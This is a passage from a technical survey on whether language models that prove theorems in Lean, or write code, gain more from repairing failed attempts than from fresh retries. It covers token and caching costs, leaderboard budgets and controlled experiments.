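A widely quoted case from Numina-Lean-Agent, which runs Claude Opus 4.5 in a general coding agent, is even weaker evidence. On problem B4 of the 2025 Putnam competition, ten independent rounds failed and five rounds of refinement succeeded. If refinement did not help and every round had the same 8% chance of success, ten rounds would all fail 43% of the time, and five rounds would include a success 34% of the time. Both would happen about 15% of the time, so the case is compatible with no benefit from refinement.

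### Cached input and the price of a long loop

Each turn of a long conversation requires the model to read everything that came before. Providers store this text in a cache and charge less for reading it again, typically about a tenth of the normal input price. Suppose that each of K turns adds t tokens of new input. The totals are

```
new input:          K · t
input read again:   K(K − 1)/2 · t
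```

If each turn adds t tokens, the model reads 10t new tokens over ten turns and rereads 45t. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, rereading adds 45% to the input cost. Over 50 turns, the model rereads 1,225t, which adds 245%. Yao's cost figures treat cached input as free, which is tolerable for ten calls but could seriously understate the input cost of a run that uses all 50.

The discount for cached input also varies. *Eureka* uses DeepSeek's prices for its Flash model, which are $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. At these prices, rereading earlier turns from the cache would add only 49% to the input cost of 50 turns. Because a million tokens can cost anywhere from 0.3 to 60 cents, a total token count is a poor guide to the cost of a run unless it is broken down into new input, cached input and output.

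AxProverBase writes a new prompt for every iteration, so in the tests by Moalla and colleagues at most 0.5% of its input came from the cache, compared with 74 to 94% for h1. Because the model wrote out a whole proof each time, output made up 89% of AxProverBase's cost of $17.39 per problem, compared with 34% of h1's $9.00.

Very long conversations can lower the pass rate, even though caching makes it cheaper to reread earlier turns. Moalla and colleagues varied how many turns Gemini 3 Flash could take before it had to summarize its work and continue from the summary. It solved 50 of the 100 PutnamBench problems with a limit of one turn, 72 with a limit of ten and 60 with a limit of 200. The share of cached input rose from 0.2% at the one-turn limit to 86% at the 200-turn limit, but the model seems to have worked less well with so much old material in its context.

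More reasoning per turn was a better use of money. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of problems it solved from 89 to 99 out of 100 and cut the cost from $20.63 to $5.34 each, because it needed far fewer attempts to compile. Requena and colleagues also found that raising Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of iterations, and cost less.

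The price of the same work depends on how the user pays. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a run that cost less than $5 per problem on a flat-rate subscription and would have cost about $29 at the provider's normal rates. Comparisons should use the normal rates, since the cost per problem on a subscription also depends on how much of the subscription the user uses.

Long loops can be cheap on easier material, such as verified software. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a public benchmark of Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark's creators had identified proof writing as the main obstacle for leading models.

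### Budgets on the PutnamBench leaderboard

The PutnamBench leaderboard has a column for each system's budget but no common unit. These are some of the entries from January 2026, as Requena and colleagues reproduce them:

| System | Problems solved | Budget as listed |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover, $1,400 limit | 668 | average $68 |
| Aleph Prover, $400 limit | 637 | average $54 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 processor per problem |
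| Hilbert | 462 | average pass@1840 |
| Seed-Prover | 329 | "medium" |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | pass@1, average of 100 tool calls |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | pass@184 |

Readers cannot rank these systems by cost. The entry for Seed-Prover lists a setting of the system instead of an amount, so the leaderboard evidently accepted results without a usable budget. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a budget. *Beyond the Library* estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 costs about $168 per problem, based on processor rental prices in April 2026.

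Rute (2026), writing on the Lean community's forum, explains why similar systems can have very different values of k. Some developers multiply together the numbers of attempts at every level of the system. Others count only independent runs, even if each run makes thousands of model calls. Hilbert and Aleph Prover are both expensive systems that use general-purpose models to help break theorems into parts, but their pass@k figures differ greatly.

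A reported dollar limit can also be the sum of the limits on several runs. Aleph Prover first solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem. Logical Intelligence then ran it on the other 172 with a limit of $300 and more use of expensive models, and it solved 137. The score of 637 "at $400" is the total of the two runs, and a single run with a $400 limit might have scored higher or lower.

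Aleph Prover completed the benchmark in August 2026, at an average of $73.98 per solved problem. Since then, price has distinguished the leading systems better than the number of problems solved. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in one run each and the last two with extra runs, at an estimated average of $17.86 per problem including failed attempts. Humanfia, another simple loop, also solved 670 with GPT-5.5 but spent five times as much as h1. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, h1 solved 598 problems at an estimated $1.08 each.

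Harder benchmarks still show large differences in ability. FATE-X has 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. AxProverBase solved 24% of them with Opus 4.5, while h1 solved 90% with GPT-5.6 Sol, at $38 per problem. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 14 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which are at a similar level.

Lean Eval also ranks systems by the number of problems solved, using proofs submitted by outside entrants. Axiom Math's prover leads the public leaderboard with 264 solved. Comparator checks that each proof is valid, but the proof does not show how many attempts, tokens or dollars its author needed to find it.

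## Experiments that separate repair from simply trying again

Most of the systems described so far combine repair with other changes, such as more candidates, search tools or a different prompt, so their scores cannot be used to isolate the effect of repair. A controlled experiment changes one part of the prompt at a time and gives fresh retries the same budget as repair. Researchers first did this with ordinary programs, where tests replace Lean as the checker.

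### Early results on program code

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Python problems. Each model wrote several programs, and if all of them failed the tests, it explained each failure and wrote a corrected version. The baseline was the same total number of programs written without repair.

For GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, whether repair beat fresh sampling depended on how the budget was split between first drafts and repairs. Ten first drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 5% higher, in relative terms, than 20 fresh programs. Two first drafts with ten repairs each did 3% worse than 22 fresh programs. The best setting gained about 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on the same problems.

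Measuring the budget by the number of programs makes repair look slightly better than it is, because the explanations also use tokens. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting all the tokens that the models wrote, and found much the same pattern. They did not count prompt tokens, which make up most of the total in a long chain of repairs.

Repair was much more effective with better explanations of the errors. When GPT-4 repaired 40 of its own failed programs, 33.3% of the repairs passed with its own explanations and 52.6% with explanations from human programmers. GPT-4's explanations were clearly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans. Lean reports exactly where a proof fails, but the model still has to work out the cause.

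### One failed proof, many prompts

Li and Li applied this approach to Lean. They paired each of 167 difficult miniF2F problems with one failed proof and its diagnostic, then varied what the prompt included. Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, generated four independent attempts with each prompt. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did the same on 137 of the problems, using its own failed proofs.

Some prompts contained a diagnostic from a different problem. One set of these was chosen at random, and another matched the correct diagnostic in error type and approximate length. If any diagnostic would help, perhaps by making the model more careful, a wrong one should help as much as the right one.

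The table gives the number of problems solved in four tries. The fresh retry includes a short instruction to produce a correct, complete proof. All the other prompts add a notice that an earlier attempt failed.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice only | 33 | 35 |
| Correct diagnostic | 41 | 30 |
| Random wrong diagnostic | 39 | 32 |
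| Matched wrong diagnostic | 47 | 32 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and correct diagnostic | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and random wrong diagnostic | 26 | 16 |
| Failed proof and matched wrong diagnostic | 27 | 12 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Repair using the failed proof and its diagnostic did not beat a fresh retry on either model. For Qwen, repair was 3.0 percentage points worse, but the 95% interval runs from 8.4 points worse to 2.4 points better, so the two may be equally good. For DeepSeek, repair was clearly worse, by 16.1 points (95% interval 10.2 to 22.6).

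Adding the failed proof to the failure notice cut the number of solved problems by about half for both models. The prompt's extra length does not explain the drop, because adding another theorem's failed proof lengthened the prompt similarly and did no measurable harm.

Qwen did use the diagnostic. With the failed proof in the prompt, the correct diagnostic raised the count from 18 to 40, while wrong ones raised it only to 26 or 27. Without the failed proof, correct diagnostics were no better than wrong ones. The diagnostic therefore helped Qwen overcome the disadvantage of having the failed proof in the prompt, which a fresh retry does not have. DeepSeek showed no such recovery, possibly because of the renamed Mathlib theorems described earlier.

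Even for Qwen, most of the recovery came from diagnostics that amounted to an instruction to stop writing Lean 3. On the 50 problems whose failed proofs were in Lean 3, Qwen solved 8 with the failed proof alone, 25 with the diagnostic added and 31 with a fresh retry. On the other 117 problems, it solved 10, 15 and 14 respectively.

The wording of the baseline prompt matters more than any of this. Without the one-line instruction to produce a correct, complete proof, Qwen solved only 15 problems. If only the repair prompt had included this instruction, the rise from 15 to 40 would have looked like an effect of repair. Li and Li also put strings of random words before the instruction, and Qwen solved between 42 and 49 problems depending on the string. A gap of five problems between two prompts is therefore weak evidence that their content made the difference.

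The data rule out a large benefit from any of the kinds of feedback tested. After correction for 16 comparisons, the largest plausible advantage of any kind over a fresh retry is about six points.

A scoring error could have distorted the comparison. The first version of the checking code missed one form of Lean's warning about `sorry` and accepted 224 incomplete proofs. Only seven came from prompts that included the failed proof, so the error mostly inflated the scores of the other prompts, including the fresh retries. Li and Li corrected the scores and then rechecked all 7,217 remaining proofs.

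### How often models copy a failed proof

When the prompt contained the model's own failed proof, Qwen returned an exact copy (ignoring comments and spacing) in 16.6% of tries and DeepSeek in 60.8%. These copies were wasted attempts, because Lean had already rejected the proof. When Li and Li substituted another theorem's proof, Qwen reproduced its own earlier proof in only 0.6% of tries and DeepSeek in 1.6%.

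By a rough calculation, copying could account for more than four fifths of DeepSeek's loss. With only the failure notice, DeepSeek produced 92 accepted proofs in 548 tries. With the failed proof in the prompt, it produced 25. If 60.8% of the tries with only the notice had been copies and the rest had succeeded at the usual rate, about 36 would have passed. For Qwen, copying could account for only about 30% of the loss by the same calculation. Both estimates assume that the models copy equally often on easy and hard problems, and they would be lower if copying happened mainly on the hard ones.

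Qwen also produced fewer exact copies of the failed proof when it had the correct diagnostic (11.4% of tries), but it produced near-copies just as often. It seems to have changed a tactic or two and kept the rest. Repair is supposed to make small changes like these, but they work only if the failed proof was nearly right.

### Chains of 64 attempts

A single repair might understate what a longer loop can do, so Li and Li ran chains of up to 64 attempts, with ten chains per problem. Each model had a different set of 11 problems. As the history grew, the harness dropped the oldest attempts, so late prompts typically held the last seven attempts for Qwen and the last 18 for DeepSeek.

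The next table gives the share of chains that ended in an accepted proof. The figures in brackets are the differences from fresh retries, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Kept from earlier attempts | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (64 fresh retries) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Proofs and diagnostics | 44.5% (−18.3; −41.8 to +5.3) | 24.5% (−50.7; −66.4 to −34.5) |
| Proofs only | 22.7% (−40.1; −62.2 to −17.0) | 24.5% (−50.7; −67.6 to −33.6) |
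| Diagnostics only | 63.6% (+0.8; −13.2 to +16.4) | 67.3% (−8.0; −26.2 to +6.5) |
| Matched wrong diagnostics only | 57.3% (−5.6; −26.2 to +13.7) | 81.8% (+6.5; −3.4 to +18.3) |

The pattern is the same as with a single repair. Keeping failed proofs hurts both models, and correct diagnostics offset part of the loss for Qwen but none for DeepSeek. Chains that keep only diagnostics do about as well as fresh retries.

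Qwen's repair chains were slightly ahead of fresh retries after four attempts, solving 25.5% of the problems compared with 23.8%, but they were behind after 16 attempts, with 36.4% compared with 45.6%. Repetition is a likely reason, since 65.7% of the attempts in these chains exactly repeated an earlier proof from the same chain. At that rate, a full chain of 64 attempts contains about 22 different proofs. Twenty-two fresh retries would solve about 50% of the problems, so repetition alone could explain most of the gap at 64 attempts.

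With so few problems, the size of Qwen's deficit is uncertain. If one problem is left out, the estimate ranges from −25.1 to −12.1 points, depending on which one. The fresh-retry score is also inexact. An earlier batch of 640 retries per problem gave 67.1% instead of 62.8%, mainly because of three problems that Qwen solved at most three times in 640 tries.

### Equal numbers of tokens

Li and Li also compared the methods under equal token limits, some of which charge repair for the history in its prompts:

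| Limit per chain | Repair compared with fresh retries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 200,000 input and output tokens | −25.9 points | −50.4 to −2.4 |
| Qwen, 20,000 output tokens | −0.4 points | −19.2 to +17.7 |
| DeepSeek, 200,000 input and output tokens | −73.5 points | −89.8 to −53.5 |
| DeepSeek, 5,000 output tokens | −28.2 points | −43.0 to −15.2 |

The interval for Qwen in the first row excludes zero, but an exact test on the same 11 problems gave a p-value of 0.066, so that result is borderline.

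Qwen's repairs averaged 1,640 output tokens, compared with 2,696 for a fresh retry, but they used much more input. A limit on output tokens therefore allows more repairs than retries, while a limit on all tokens allows far fewer. Actual prices fall between these two cases, because input tokens usually cost less than output tokens. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, a Qwen repair costs about 1.4 times as much as a fresh retry, before any discount for cached input.

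These results apply to a particular kind of loop. Li and Li switched off Qwen's extended reasoning, chose problems Qwen rarely solved, and put failed proofs into the prompt without editing or summarizing them. Each one-step test used a single failed proof per theorem, and a different proof might have been easier to repair. The researchers had also used four of the 11 problems in Qwen's long chains to develop their prompts.

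### The same comparison on small code models

Two 2026 studies of program code used similar controls. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small Qwen coding models up to eight retries on 378 Python tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
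| Task only (fresh retry) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with test results scored 12.2 points higher than no retries but 6.1 points lower than fresh retries, so whether repair seems to work depends on the baseline. Including test results gave no measurable improvement over saying only that the program had failed. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries.

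Verma found that the harm from showing the failed program shrinks as the model's first attempts improve, with a correlation of 0.96 over six configurations. Part of this correlation arises because a model that solves more tasks at the first attempt has fewer left to retry, and so fewer points to lose. As a share of the tasks that needed a retry, the loss is 14 to 18% for the four configurations with up to 3 billion parameters, 11% for a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion and 7% for the Qwen model with 7 billion. The larger models still lose less, but six configurations are too few to establish a trend.

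İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, looked only at hard cases. Three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had failed at a task eight times each, which left 290 pairs of task and model. Four more attempts solved the following numbers of them:

| Retry prompt | Solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Task only (fresh retry) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |
| Facts from the failed tests only | 15 |
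| Failed program and generic remarks in the same format | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

These results closely resemble Qwen's in Lean. Including the failed program made results worse, adding specific evidence about the failure made up for the loss, and the two together did as well as fresh retries. The two best prompts solved largely different cases, and each solved 20 that the other did not. This does not prove that the prompts complement each other, because two batches of fresh retries would also solve different cases when success is this rare.

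Verma found no effect from the content of the feedback. İşcan found a clear effect, but it reversed in a further sample of 60 cases, which was too small to be conclusive. In both studies, as in the Lean experiments, feedback did not make repair better than trying again.

### Why later attempts resemble earlier ones

Copying is one explanation for the weakness of repair, but long prompts might also make models perform worse in general. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics and programming. It compared up to eight independent solutions with eight written in sequence, where each prompt contained the previous solution or all the earlier ones. Independent solutions still did better, even though the models used extended reasoning, unlike Qwen in the Lean experiments.

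Prompt length was not the main cause. When Gu and colleagues put 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of the problems per attempt, compared with 62.2% without the extra text. When the prompt instead contained earlier solutions to the same problem, the model reasoned much less before answering, and its answers were more alike. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same program three times in a chain of eight solutions, even though it kept failing the same test.

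Part of the gap came from how the final answer was chosen. With independent sampling, the researchers could pick the best of several solutions, while with the sequence they normally used the last one, even if an earlier one was better. Using the same selection method for both narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it.

Better feedback did help. Normally the harness returned errors only from a few public tests, so a model got no useful message when its program passed those but failed the hidden tests. With errors from all the tests, sequential attempts caught up for two of the three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed behind for the smallest, which has 7 billion parameters.

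Lean is closer to this last setting because it returns a diagnostic for every rejected proof. The result suggests that a capable model with complete feedback can do as well with repair as with new attempts on the same budget, but it does not show that repair does better. However, a failing test gives more information about what a program should do than many Lean errors give about how to prove a theorem.

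### Repairing single steps inside a search

Deng and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about repair in a step-by-step search. With the same number of tactics per proof state, repair raised the pass rate by 2.3 to 4.1 points. But when average times were similar, trying more tactics worked slightly better than repair, as in the earlier comparison of eight tactics without repair and five with it.

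Deng and colleagues consider average times misleading because theorems that reach the time limit inflate them. They prefer to give every theorem the same maximum time and count the proofs found within it. On this measure, repair helps at nearly every limit. With eight tactics, its lead grows from 0.6 points at 100 seconds to 2.8 points at 600 seconds. At about 50 seconds, repair can delay a proof past the limit.

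This comparison shows that adding repair to a given search is worthwhile if there is time to spare. But it compares searches with the same number of tactics, and a search without repair often stops long before the time limit because it has run out of states to try. With eight tactics, the search without repair used an average of 200 of the 600 seconds allowed, and a search with more tactics could have used the rest. The best result with repair was 38.8%, and Deng and colleagues did not test whether a search without repair could match it by using more than eight tactics.

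The repair model is also much larger than the model that proposes the tactics, so some of the gain may come simply from using a stronger model. An experiment could test this by having the larger model propose new tactics without seeing the failed tactic or its error message.

The gain was larger on Lean Workbook, a collection of competition-style problems, where the search had no help finding relevant theorems. Allowing up to two repairs per failed tactic raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 42.9% on 98 problems and from 19.1% to 31.5% on another 89. The number of tactics was again the same with and without repair.

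Repairing one tactic is easier than repairing a whole proof, but the repair model still fixed only 6.2% of nearly 90,000 rejected tactics in one run. It fixed 14.6% of the tactics that had made no progress but only 1.8% of type mismatches, which often mean that the approach is wrong. A bad repair wastes some time but does not commit the prover to a failed plan, because the search keeps other branches open.

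### Why other systems gain from repair

These experiments seem to conflict with the results for AxProverBase, where showing Claude its last attempt and Lean's response produced the largest gain of any component. Goedel-Prover-V2 also did slightly better with repair than with the same number of plain samples. Several differences between the systems could explain the conflict, but only some of these explanations have direct support.

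How much repair appears to help depends on how the budget is counted. Verma measured this directly and found that repair looks much better against a single attempt than against an equal number of fresh retries. Most of Goedel-Prover-V2's gain from two repair rounds also disappears when the number of candidates is equal. The choice of unit cannot explain AxProverBase's result, though, because plain sampling improved too slowly there to catch up.

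There is also good evidence that draft quality matters. Olausson and colleagues found that, at nearly equal budgets, many drafts with one repair each did better than a few drafts with many repairs. Prover Agent showed the same pattern in Lean, where repair was worthwhile after 50 drafts but not after one or ten. A harness that repairs only its most promising draft avoids much of the harm from continuing with a bad plan. The models in Li and Li's Lean experiments, by contrast, had to repair whatever failed proof they received.

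Training for repair is a plausible explanation with partial support. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on failed proofs during reinforcement learning, whereas the studies by Li and Li, Verma and İşcan used models as released. Training on damaged proofs greatly raises the rate at which models repair similar ones. *Compile to Compress* is the closest to a direct test, because it reports that learning to repair improved two provers and it controls for the additional training. But it counts attempts instead of tokens, and its search could also start again from the theorem.

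The evidence on memory is less direct. AxProverBase proved more theorems when the model kept notes than when it saw its last five attempts. Li and Li found that dropping the failed proofs and keeping the diagnostics removed most or all of the penalty. These results suggest that giving the model a summary is safer than giving it the raw proofs. Neither study compared a summary with fresh retries, so the idea that good notes would make repair the better choice is still a conjecture.

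Diagnostics could be more useful to a model that can search Mathlib, as AxProverBase's can, because it could look up the current name of a renamed theorem. DeepSeek had no such tool. However, a model making a fresh retry could search Mathlib too, and none of these experiments compares repair with fresh retries using the same search tools.

Model strength is the hardest explanation to test because the strongest models usually come with better tools and more reasoning. Larger models lost less in the studies by Verma and Gu and colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation. But GPT-4's gains in 2023 were modest, and Claude did no better than Gemini in AxProverBase until the loop gave them feedback.

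Another difference is how often a fresh retry succeeds. Repair is worthwhile if it is more likely to succeed than a new attempt. Claude rarely proved a PutnamBench problem in one go, so even a small chance of repairing a proof could be an improvement. Claude could also leave gaps in a proof and fill them later. Qwen solved 27% of its problems with four fresh retries, which is much harder for repair to beat. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by varying problem difficulty within one system.

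Li and Li propose three checks for systems that repair whole proofs: compare repair with fresh attempts, replace the diagnostics with wrong ones, and remove or replace the failed proof. Running these checks on AxProverBase with Claude, using the same search tools and token limit in every condition, would test several of these explanations at once.
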